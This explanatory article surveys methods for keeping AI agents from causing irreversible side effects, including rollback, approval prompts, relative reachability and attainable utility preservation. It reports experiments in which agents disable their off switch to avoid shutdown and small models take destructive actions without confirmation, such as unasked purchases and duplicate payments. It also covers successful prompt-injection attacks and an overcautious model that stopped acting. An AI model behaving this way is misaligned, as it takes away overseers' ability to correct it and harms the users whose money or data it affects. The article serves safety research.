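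However, the snapshots cover only the working folder, so restoring one doesn't undo network requests or calls to outside services. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), Google's kit for building agents can likewise rewind a session, but not the wider state of the app or anything outside it.

Other designs prepare to undo a change before making it. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a whole database, including the information needed to reverse the deletion. Each tool therefore has three parts: one saves the information needed to reverse the change, one makes the change, and one can restore the earlier state. Tools that send outside email or make payments lack the third part. When several agents share a system, the software delays such actions until every agent ahead in the queue has committed its work.

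*MemTX* (2026) applies staged commits to an agent's beliefs. A new conclusion stays tentative until the agent commits it, and tentative conclusions block irreversible actions. For example, an agent that concludes a customer is owed a refund cannot pay it while that conclusion is tentative. The payment is still irreversible, but it is less likely to rest on a half-finished plan.

Such tools are still rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any kind of rollback, and even fewer could undo effects on the outside world.

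*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The third condition rules out undoing most communication. Deleting a message does not make its readers forget it, and a backup cannot make a disclosed password secret again. Repaying money only compensates for a loss, and may come after the loss has done harm.

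Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let somebody else change it, and then restored the agent's snapshot, which erased the other person's change. A program that merged the versions kept both changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for somebody to resolve. In a similar test with a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that somebody had since added. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so the unreachability penalty would be zero with the starting-state baseline, even though the added row was lost.

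### Asking before a destructive step

An agent can ask for approval before taking a step it cannot undo, but this is hard because someone has to decide which steps need approval. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive. According to the standard, these labels are untrustworthy unless their source is trusted.

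Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 such tools into five classes. Of the 203 that do more than read, they placed 115 in the least reversible class. But these ratings are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI assistant, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might notice a change and who could reverse it.

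They also replayed recordings of an agent at work, some of which contained successful attacks. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the recordings with successful attacks. If the agent had been required to ask the user before every write, it would have asked before 18 of these actions. A stricter rule would have made it ask before all 29, including the other 11, which were visits to web pages. Such visits look like reading but can send information out. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule added only nine questions, but under either rule the agent would have asked about 1.6 questions per run. The recordings don't show whether the user would have said no.

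In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested whether small models can learn to ask before taking destructive actions. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and tasks, and labeled each tool as pure calculation, read, write or destructive. A destructive action deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email therefore counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. The agent must propose every destructive action and wait for the user to agree. A program then replays the agent's actions and checks them against the labels, so the score does not depend on another model's rating.

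A model with four billion parameters took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks, although it had instructions to ask first. It asked before two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending anything. After training on correct examples, it took no destructive actions without confirmation and completed 99 per cent of the tasks, up from 53 per cent.

The researchers then tested the model on 17 online-shop tools it had never seen. The untrained model took 7 unconfirmed destructive actions in 547 tasks, while versions trained on two mixes of data took 37 and 24. The trained versions bought items without asking, and sometimes paid again when the user questioned the wording of their answer. Kovalenko and Redchych think these versions had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. The model had never seen the labels, but adding them to the tool descriptions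 and varying the tool names in training only reduced the number from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

Larger models also make mistakes of this kind. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li, in which leading models repeated an action in 56 to 74 per cent of cases where they could not tell whether the first attempt had worked, or where the same request reached them twice. Giving each request a unique key, which lets the service recognise duplicates without relying on the model's judgement, cut repeats about sevenfold.

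Some training made agents safer mainly by making them do less. Kovalenko and Redchych added training examples in which the right tool was missing and the model had to decline. One three-billion-parameter model trained on these examples broke no safety rules on the shop tasks, but its average number of actions per task fell from 6.2 to 0.01. It completed 17 per cent of the tasks, half as many as the version trained without those examples.

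## How does relative reachability measure lost options?

Since the unreachability penalty is already at its maximum after one irreversible step, a robot that has broken the eggs for an omelette has no reason to spare the plates. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this the "what the hell effect". To remove it, Krakovna and colleagues look at all possible states instead of only the baseline. Their measure, relative reachability, is

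$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. For each state $s$, we take how easily the agent could have reached it from the baseline $s'_t$ and subtract how easily it can reach it from its actual state $s_t$. If the result is negative, we replace it with 0. The average over all states is 0 if no state has become harder to reach, and approaches 1 as the agent cuts off nearly everything.

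### Gains and delays

Replacing negative results with 0 is called truncation, and it prevents new options from making up for lost ones. Suppose an agent breaks a vase, which makes ten states unreachable, and builds a shelf, which makes ten others reachable. A measure that added up gains and losses would come to zero, but relative reachability counts the ten lost states in full. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with *empowerment*, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states. Empowerment may stay the same when an agent destroys one object and replaces it with another.

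The truncated penalty also has a drawback, which showed up in a gridworld where the agent could disable its own off switch. If the agent did nothing, the episode ended before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents with the truncated penalty disabled the switch, presumably because staying on gave them more options than the baseline did, and this penalty ignores gains. Agents left the switch alone when the penalty used the absolute difference, which counts gains as well as losses. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can hinder useful changes.

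As with unreachability, the measure can be undiscounted ($\gamma_r = 1$), so that delays don't count, or discounted. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a broken vase that the agent can mend. The breakage doesn't affect the undiscounted measure, because every state with an intact vase is still reachable. The discounted measure counts the time the repair would take.

For example, suppose the only two states are an intact vase and a broken one, and that mending the vase takes 100 steps. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, breaking the vase reduces the reachability of the intact state from 1 to 0.37, so the average loss across the two states is about 0.32. If nobody could mend the vase, the average loss would be 0.5. Neither version considers what restoring a state requires besides time. If the agent can restore a state in one step, the measure treats that state as almost fully available, even if restoring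 it would be ruinously expensive.

### Breaking more than one vase

A room with $n$ vases, each intact or broken, shows how the measure responds to the amount of damage. If we ignore the agent's position, the room has $2^n$ states. While all the vases are intact, the agent can reach every one of these states, since it can break any vases it likes. After it has broken $k$ vases for good, it can reach only the $2^{n-k}$ states in which those vases are broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and the intact room as the baseline, relative reachability is

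$$\frac{2^n - 2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 1 - 2^{-k}$$

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

More damage now means a higher penalty, but each further broken vase adds only half as much as the one before, because the measure counts combinations of intact and broken vases. When the second vase breaks, half of the states in which it was intact are already out of reach, because the first vase was intact in them too. The stepwise inaction baseline would penalize each breakage separately, but the penalties would still be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, because the average always covers all $2^n$ states.

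The shrinking penalty for each additional vase can lead to very bad decisions. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, the penalty applies once, at the end of the task, and each vase the agent breaks saves time worth 0.02 in reward. With one vase in the way, breaking it would gain 0.02 and incur a penalty of 0.5, so the agent goes around it. With a hundred vases in the way, breaking them all would gain 2 and incur a penalty of just under 1, so the agent breaks them all.

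Krakovna and colleagues also calculate the penalty for swapping one loss for another. This penalty depends on which objects are left, not just how many. Suppose there are two vases, and the second would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent saves it but breaks the first. One vase survives either way, but the penalty is ¼ because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the first vase is intact.

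### Weighting the states

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that each state could have its own weight, $w_s$, which a program might learn from human feedback. Giving the most weight to the best states can backfire. If all the weight is on the state in which every vase is intact, the first breakage adds a penalty of 1 and later breakages add nothing, just as with unreachability.

To penalize the loss of each vase equally, we can put a weight of $1/n$ on each of the $n$ states in which exactly one vase survives, and 0 on all the others. The agent can reach the state in which only the third vase survives as long as the third vase is intact, since it could break the others. Breaking $k$ vases therefore makes exactly $k$ of these states unreachable and gives a penalty of $k/n$. If one vase is worth fifty times as much as another, the state in which it alone survives should get fifty times the weight.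 Nobody wants these states, so a program that learned the weights by asking people which states they prefer would probably get them wrong.

A more natural way to get the same result is to apply the measure to sets of states instead of single states, an option Krakovna mentioned on AXRP. If each vase has its own set, containing every state in which that vase is intact, each breakage makes one set unreachable. But the designer then has to list the vases, which is the kind of work that a general impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

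### The box experiment

Relative reachability worked on the box-pushing board, where the unreachability penalty had failed. Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values for every state and action and updates it after each step. Each agent played 10,000 episodes, taking random actions less and less often over the first 9,000 and none in the last 1,000. The researchers ran each version with 20 random seeds and, for each penalty, kept the best of the eight penalty weights.

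On a scale where 0 means pushing the box into the corner and 1 means taking the safe route, relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three baselines. Pushing the box into the corner cuts off far more states than pushing it to the right, because the box can then never be anywhere else.

However, the researchers chose the penalty weight by looking at the hidden score, which reflects what the designer really wants. The experiment therefore shows that a good weight exists, but not that a designer could find it without that score. Krakovna said on AXRP that a range of weights worked on this board, but that it was unclear whether this would hold in more complex environments. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

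### Being ready for later tasks

On AXRP, Krakovna described the original formula as "a bit ad hoc". *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. For example, somebody may want flowers in the vase. By this reasoning, breaking the vase would not matter if nobody had any further use for the room.

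The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to carry out tasks that it doesn't have yet:

$$r_{aux}(s_t) = \lambda\, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s_t)$$

Each possible task $i$ is to reach a goal state, $F(i)$ is the probability that this task comes next, and $V_i(s_t)$ is the reachability of its goal from the current state. The researchers make all states equally likely as goals, so $F(i) = 1/|S|$. The factor $D(s_t)$ is the chance that the current task ends at this step, which is 1 in a final state and $1-\gamma$ before that. If the only possible later task were to return to the starting state, the formula would give a reward for reversibility.

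On its own, such a reward would encourage interference. A person who eats a sandwich makes every later task involving that sandwich impossible, so the agent has an incentive to take the sandwich away. To prevent this, the researchers add an imaginary reference agent, which starts the later task from the state the world would be in if the real agent had done nothing. The real agent earns the reward for a task only when both agents have reached the goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. If the sandwich would have been eaten anyway, the reference agent can't complete any task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

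In a deterministic world, where chance plays no part, the two agents need fixed numbers of steps, $n$ and $n'$, to reach a goal. The later task is then worth $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$, which is the smaller of the two reachabilities. The smaller of two numbers equals the second minus any amount by which the second exceeds the first. If we average over all goals $g$, with $\gamma_r = \gamma$, the value of being ready for later tasks is

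$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{g} R(s'_t; g) \;-\; d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t)$$

The second term is relative reachability. The first term depends only on the baseline. The agent cannot influence the starting-state or inaction baseline, so with either one, the first term doesn't affect what the agent should do. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent's earlier actions do affect later baselines, so the first term would reward the agent for saving the sandwich after all.

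The two methods also differ in whether the total penalty for a loss grows with the length of the task. Suppose the agent causes a loss of 0.5 on its first step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the inaction baseline. Relative reachability penalizes this loss at every step until the task is over. The total penalty is about $4.8\lambda$ if the task takes 10 steps and $31.7\lambda$ if it takes 100, so the agent has a reason to hurry. In the future-tasks approach, the factor $D$ keeps the total at $0.5\lambda$ however long the task takes.

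### How well the future-tasks approach worked

Krakovna and colleagues tested the approach on several small boards. On the simplest, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. On the hardest, the agent has to collect two or three coins with the same number of boxes in the way, and it can save time by pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them. Coins disappear when the agent picks them up, so the task itself is irreversible. Another board tests whether the agent interferes with a dish of sushi on its way to a customer. The table gives the average number of side effects (or interferences, for the sushi board) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes.

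| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, estimated | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for reversibility prevented damage only where the agent could finish its task without an irreversible step. When the task required picking up a coin, which is irreversible, the agent lost that reward anyway and did no better with the boxes than an agent with no extra reward. The exact future-tasks agent went around the boxes. A version of it without the reference agent took the sushi in every episode.

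The estimated version used a small neural network to approximate how quickly the agent could get from one state to another. It was the only version that could run on the board with three coins. There it prevented about two-thirds of the damage, but it still caused about one side effect, the loss of a box, per episode.

The proof that the reference agent removes the incentive to interfere covers only deterministic worlds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will break a vase. The agent should not stop that person, but it also should not break the vase itself in the other 90 per cent of cases. For the agent to get both right, the baseline has to reflect what would have happened on this occasion, not an average over all the possibilities. A simulation can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but nobody knows how to do this in the real world.

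### Too many states to check

Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other. Ten vases have 1,024 states and about a million pairs of states, while thirty have about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. An agent also doesn't know all the states when it starts to learn. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that such measures also require the state to be observable, which limits them to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds.

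Krakovna expected that a set of representative states could stand in for all states, but anything the set leaves out is unprotected. If one state in a hundred would reveal the loss of a family heirloom, a random sample of ten will include no such state about 90 per cent of the time.

In large worlds, the agent may also be unable to reach a given state exactly. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose a version that gives partial credit for reaching similar states. A state at distance $\delta$ from the target gets a credit of $e^{-\delta}$, which is about 0.9 at a distance of 0.1. Partial credit makes sense for a chair that ends up a centimetre from where it was, but not for a replica of the heirloom.

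### Is every state worth the same?

Giving all states equal weight assumes that people are as likely to want any one state as any other, which the future-tasks approach makes explicit. A room with every vase smashed is then as likely a goal as a room with flowers on the table.

Economists have studied the same problem as a question about freedom. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that counting the options is the only way to compare people's sets of options that satisfies three plausible axioms. The first axiom is that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. The first axiom already excludes any difference in quality, since it treats a person whose only option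 is a good job as no freer than one whose only option is prison.

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) refers to the "profound arbitrariness" of counting options. Foster also notes that we end up counting them again if we don't know what a person will prefer and treat every possible ranking of the options as equally likely. That assumption is a reasonable starting point if we know nothing about people, but we know that hardly anyone wants their vases smashed.

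People seem to count options for some purposes and not for others. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare lists of hospitals that a patient could choose from. When asked which list gave more freedom, a large majority answered as if they were counting hospitals. Their answers differed a good deal on which list was better overall, though rules based on the hospitals' quality were the most common.

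The penalty also depends on how we describe the world. Suppose a room contains a vase, which is intact or broken, and a cheap digital clock, which can show any of 1,440 times or be broken. The penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5, but the penalty for breaking the clock is 0.999, because 1,440 of the clock's 1,441 states become unreachable. If the agent breaks the clock first, breaking the vase adds only about 0.0003. Breaking the vase would get the larger penalty if we ignored the time on the clock and recorded which way the vase is facing, to the nearest degree.

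On AXRP, Krakovna proposed that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. For example, it should distinguish green vases from red ones if somebody prefers green. Krakovna hoped an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features by itself, but had not tried this.

Adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ can't make up for a poor choice of what to count. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces more waste that is harmless, so the AI picks the toxic one. If the designer raises $\lambda$ far enough, the plant shuts down, and at any lower value it may keep releasing poison. The designer needs a way to make a kilogram of poison count for more than a kilogram of harmless waste.

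## How does attainable utility preservation work?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) checks how well the agent could still pursue a short list of other goals, whereas relative reachability has to compare every state of the world with every other. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains the idea with a factory robot whose designers have given it a slightly wrong goal. The designers will notice and correct the goal, but that won't help if the robot has already broken a machine it needs for the right one. Nobody can tell the robot the right goal in advance. The hope is that if it stays able to pursue many other goals, it will also stay able to pursue the right one.

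### The penalty

Besides the task reward $R$, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function $R_i$. These can be arbitrary. In the first experiments, a program gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. With $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

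where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the Q-value of action $a$ for auxiliary goal $i$. The agent never has to pursue these goals. It only keeps track of how well it could. The program then divides the penalty by a scale term, and the result reduces the task reward for that action:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing) \qquad R_{AUP} = R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 after a no-op but 9 and 2 after some action. The penalty is 1 + 4 = 5, and dividing it by the scale, 10 + 6 = 16, gives 0.3125. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the deduction is about 0.21. If the action had changed the values to 11 and 5, their sum would still be 16, but the penalty would be 1 + 1 = 2, because gains don't cancel losses.

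The scale term is there because the units of a reward are arbitrary. Multiplying both auxiliary rewards by 100 multiplies the penalty and the scale equally, so the deduction stays the same. Adding a constant to an auxiliary reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but it changes the deduction. If the constant raised every Q-value in the example by 100, the penalty would still be 5 but the scale would be 216, and the deduction would drop to about 0.016. Turner and colleagues mention that the scale could instead be the penalty for some mild action, which avoids this problem because the constant cancels out.

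Relative reachability is roughly a special case of AUP. Each auxiliary goal is then to reach one particular state, and only losses count.

### How the agent learns

The simplest version of AUP is model-free, which means that the agent learns from experience without predicting what its actions will do. It keeps a table of Q-values for each auxiliary goal and another for the AUP reward. Each time it takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, the program does the following:

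1. For each auxiliary goal, it computes a target, $R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$. This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.
2. It moves the old estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ part of the way towards the target. If the estimate is 8, the target is 9 and the learning rate is 0.5, the new estimate is 8.5.
3. It uses the auxiliary tables to work out the penalty, the scale and $R_{AUP}(s,a)$.
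4. It updates the last table in the same way, with $R_{AUP}$ as the reward.

A single step therefore updates every table, so the agent doesn't have to practise each auxiliary goal separately. At first the auxiliary estimates are wrong, so the penalty is wrong too. But Turner and colleagues proved that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the auxiliary values converge, so the penalty does too, and then the values for the AUP reward converge.

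The agent can still do damage while it learns. In the experiments, it acted at random for 4,000 episodes before it began to follow its AUP table.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable so that it has less reason to resist shutdown. Suppose people are about to turn the agent off. If it does nothing, its auxiliary goals will soon be worth nothing, since an agent that is off can't pursue them. If it disables the switch, they might still be worth 10 and 6. A penalty that counts only losses would be zero for disabling the switch, whereas one that counts the absolute difference would be 16. For the same reason, relative reachability did better in its off-switch test when it counted gains too.

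However, AUP also penalizes the agent for harmless gains, such as finding a faster route or repairing a machine. Accepting shutdown is also only part of being easy to correct. Alexander Turner said on AXRP in 2021 that AUP does little to stop an agent from manipulating people, except where manipulation is a way to gain power, so he would not call a capable AUP agent "corrigible", the usual term for an agent that lets people correct it.

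The formula can also give too small a penalty for disabling the switch if shutdown is a few steps away. $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of idling for one step and then pursuing goal $i$ as well as possible. For nearly any goal, that means disabling the switch on the next step. Idling once therefore barely reduces how well the agent can achieve the goal, so disabling the switch now counts as a small change. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty is 1 when it should be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 for $\gamma = 0.996$.

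An agent with a model of the world can solve this with inaction rollouts, which predict what happens if it does nothing for several steps. It compares acting and then idling with idling throughout. By the end, the agent is still on in the first case and off in the second, so the penalty is large.

### Three small tests

Turner and colleagues tested these choices on boards with a few dozen states. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and a hidden score drops by 2 if it causes a side effect. *Options* is the box-pushing board again, where the direct route traps the box in a corner. In *Damage*, the agent may bump into a person pacing back and forth. In *Correction*, the agent is shut off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. It can't reach the goal in that time, so the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and not finish the task.

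| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails |
| AUP, model-free | passes | passes | fails |
| AUP with rollouts | passes | passes | passes |

Model-free AUP failed *Correction* because it compares only one step ahead. It left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, but with $\lambda$ that high, an agent will never finish any of these tasks. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's net reward is $1-\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 1.

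The table doesn't show that AUP is better than relative reachability in general. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and counted gains. They also used two boards to test for offsetting and interference, and AUP with rollouts passed both.

More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough, though the default was 30. If the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of goals before one resembled "don't push the box into the corner". Turner and colleagues therefore concluded that these values tend to change together.

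### A larger test: SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test and said that AUP and relative reachability both needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tried AUP on that test.

SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. Cells in the eight squares around the agent don't come to life or die on their own, so the agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it. The levels are random and have billions of possible states.

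The green patterns are the equivalent of the vase. They don't affect the agent's reward, but a hidden score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from how they would have been without the agent's interference. Disturbing one pattern usually adds about 4 to the score. In three of the four tasks, the agent has to build grey cells in marked areas. One of these is easy, one has more green cells in the way, and one has "spawners" that produce yellow cells at random. In the fourth, the agent has to remove red cells.

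There were too many states for an agent to learn the values of goals that give each state its own random reward, so the researchers used a single learned goal. An agent first took 100,000 random steps, and the researchers used the images it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed each image to one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned the Q-values for this goal. The agent then trained on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became strong. The penalty had no scale term.

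The researchers compared AUP with PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms, without a penalty. They also tried a "naive" penalty for every cell that had changed since the start of the level, and a version of AUP whose auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the values in a shrunken image.

| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with PPO | AUP's reward, compared with PPO | Naive penalty, compared with AUP |
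|---|---|---|---|
| Build, easy | 28% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build, with spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar | far fewer side effects, less reward |

The naive penalty protected green cells well when little changed without the agent, because the agent then caused nearly every difference from the start. With spawners, the grid kept changing on its own, and the agent wandered around without finishing the task.

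AUP also leaves more room for changes that the agent can reverse. Turner and colleagues proved that if the agent can get from one state to another and back, with neither trip taking more than $k$ steps, the value of a goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

These experiments use $\gamma = 0.97$, so a trip of five steps can reduce a value by at most about 4.7, while an irreversible change can reduce it by up to 33. The agent could therefore move crates and put them back with only a small penalty.

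AUP's higher reward on two tasks is odd, because a penalty can only help an agent that has not yet found the best possible behaviour. The researchers suggest the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. DQN learned slowly on the easy task but eventually earned more reward than AUP, and it did very badly with spawners. The random weighted sum was less useful than the autoencoder on the easy task and made almost no difference on the task of removing red cells. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the random weighted sum did with spawners.

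In further runs on the easy task, AUP's results depended heavily on the settings. It had fewer side effects than PPO at every setting tested, but its side effects tended to increase as the agent trained on more levels. At high penalty weights, the agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals also worked worse than one, and the researchers could not explain why. If the values of different goals change together, extra goals should be unnecessary but not harmful. One possible reason is that the agent learned some of the extra values badly.

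### What later work has scaled up

SafeLife is still a game, and the agents had millions of steps to practise. Researchers have since adapted AUP to agents that don't know the exact state of the world and to language models, but each adaptation drops part of the original method.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces known states with beliefs. If $b$ is the agent's belief about the state before an action and $b'$ is its belief afterwards, the penalty is

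$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| \bar u_i(b') - \bar u_i(b) \right|$$

where each of the $k$ functions $u_i$ scores a state from 0 to 1, and $\bar u_i(b)$ is the average score that the agent expects if it holds belief $b$. For example, $u_i$ could be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 95 to 75 per cent, the difference for that score is 0.2. However, $u_i$ scores the state itself, whereas a Q-value measures what the agent could achieve from there. To protect future options, the designer has to build them into the scores.

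In Nayebi's design, this penalty ranks fourth of five objectives, after deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth, and ahead of the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the others. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to propose an action and wait for approval.

Another theorem covers many decisions and allows for errors in learning, but its conditions are very restrictive. It requires a safety margin, which can't exceed the fourth weight, to be larger than $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of all the weights. That sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below one-ninth, and an agent with so low a $\gamma$ would give little weight to anything beyond its next step.

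The main paper contains no experiments. Nayebi suggests measuring impact by how much a language model's internal state changes, and says this works for chats of about 4,000 tokens. Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data, and tasks such as controlling robots and writing code have too many possible actions for the current version.

Kovalenko and Redchych note that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when testing models, not when training them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty like AUP's while the agent is running. Like AUP's, it sums absolute differences from a cautious baseline action, but it uses scores from other models instead of Q-values, so nobody has to compute what the agent could achieve. The penalty weight rises after each violation and falls otherwise, which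 steers the violation rate towards a chosen target.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action was, and five copies of a smaller model rated it for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, a target of 15 per cent cut violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without reducing the reward. In another, a target of 10 per cent cut them from 30 to 8.2 per cent, but the reward fell by about a quarter. In a gridworld where the risk of harm changed with the seasons, the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for ordinary AUP with a fixed weight, at almost the same rate of harm.

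The gridworld test used Q-values, as AUP does. But the adventure-game results provide little evidence about preserving options, because the scores there measure the action itself and not what the agent can still do afterwards. The method also becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, and the same problem arises with any irreversible loss.

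A simpler approach is to penalise a known harm directly. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents could do each other favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the share of favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, while the share of requests that agents granted fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Unlike AUP, this approach required the designers to specify in advance which harm to avoid.

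Turner became less hopeful about using impact measures to control very powerful AI. He told the AXRP podcast that even if developers could set how much impact an AI may have, competition would push some of them to set it too high.

### Do the values of unrelated goals change together?

AUP protects a goal that nobody has specified only if the agent's ability to achieve it changes along with its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. On AXRP, Turner gave everyday examples that offer some support for such a link: dying prevents you from achieving any goal, while becoming faster helps with many. But these examples concern the agent's own condition, and breaking somebody's vase may leave the agent as capable as before.

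Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested the assumption on two of the small boards. An agent followed its policy for ten steps and then received a goal it had not seen in training. On the *Options* board, the AUP agent did better than an agent with no penalty on 78 per cent of 1,000 random goals. On the *Damage* board, it did better on only 49 per cent, though its average score was slightly higher. Turner was unsure why the results differed.

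One possible reason is that pushing the box into a corner removes options, whereas removing a person from the board may help with a random goal as often as it hinders. AUP still avoids the person because it penalises both gains and losses. If that is right, the penalty on gains protected the person, rather than the preservation of value for most goals.

Turner also worked out what an agent should do if it will learn its true goal at some random later time. Until then, it should maximise

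$$\bar R(s) + w\left(\mathbb{E}_R[V_R(s)] - \mathbb{E}_R[V_R(s^{\varnothing})]\right)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of all the rewards that people might turn out to want, $V_R(s)$ is the value attainable under one of them, and $s^{\varnothing}$ is the state if the agent had done nothing. The weight $w$ is larger when a correction is more likely at each step. This supports keeping many goals attainable, but here gains earn a reward, whereas AUP penalises them. The difference arises because the calculation assumes that people can always deliver the correction. AUP penalises gains precisely because an agent might prevent that.

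Random goals also become less informative as the world grows. Take the room with $n$ vases again, and suppose that each of its $2^n$ states has a random reward between 0 and 1 and that the agent can quickly reach any available state and stay there. With $N$ states available, the best reward it can get averages $N/(N+1)$. With one vase, breaking it lowers this average from 0.67 to 0.5, a loss of a quarter. With ten vases, breaking the first lowers it from 0.9990 to 0.9981, a loss of about 0.1 per cent, because the remaining half of the states still contains one that is nearly as good. Relative reachability would give a penalty of 0.5 for the same breakage.

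This makes the choice of auxiliary goals important. When the interviewer on AXRP raised the problem of goals that depend on the position of every molecule, Turner replied that auxiliary goals should have the same format as the task reward, which might describe the world in terms of objects. Turner and colleagues also suggest training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make things, and using those tasks as its auxiliary goals. The robot would then detect any action that affected its ability to do them. The designer wouldn't have to list every kind of damage, but would still have to choose tasks that cover what matters.

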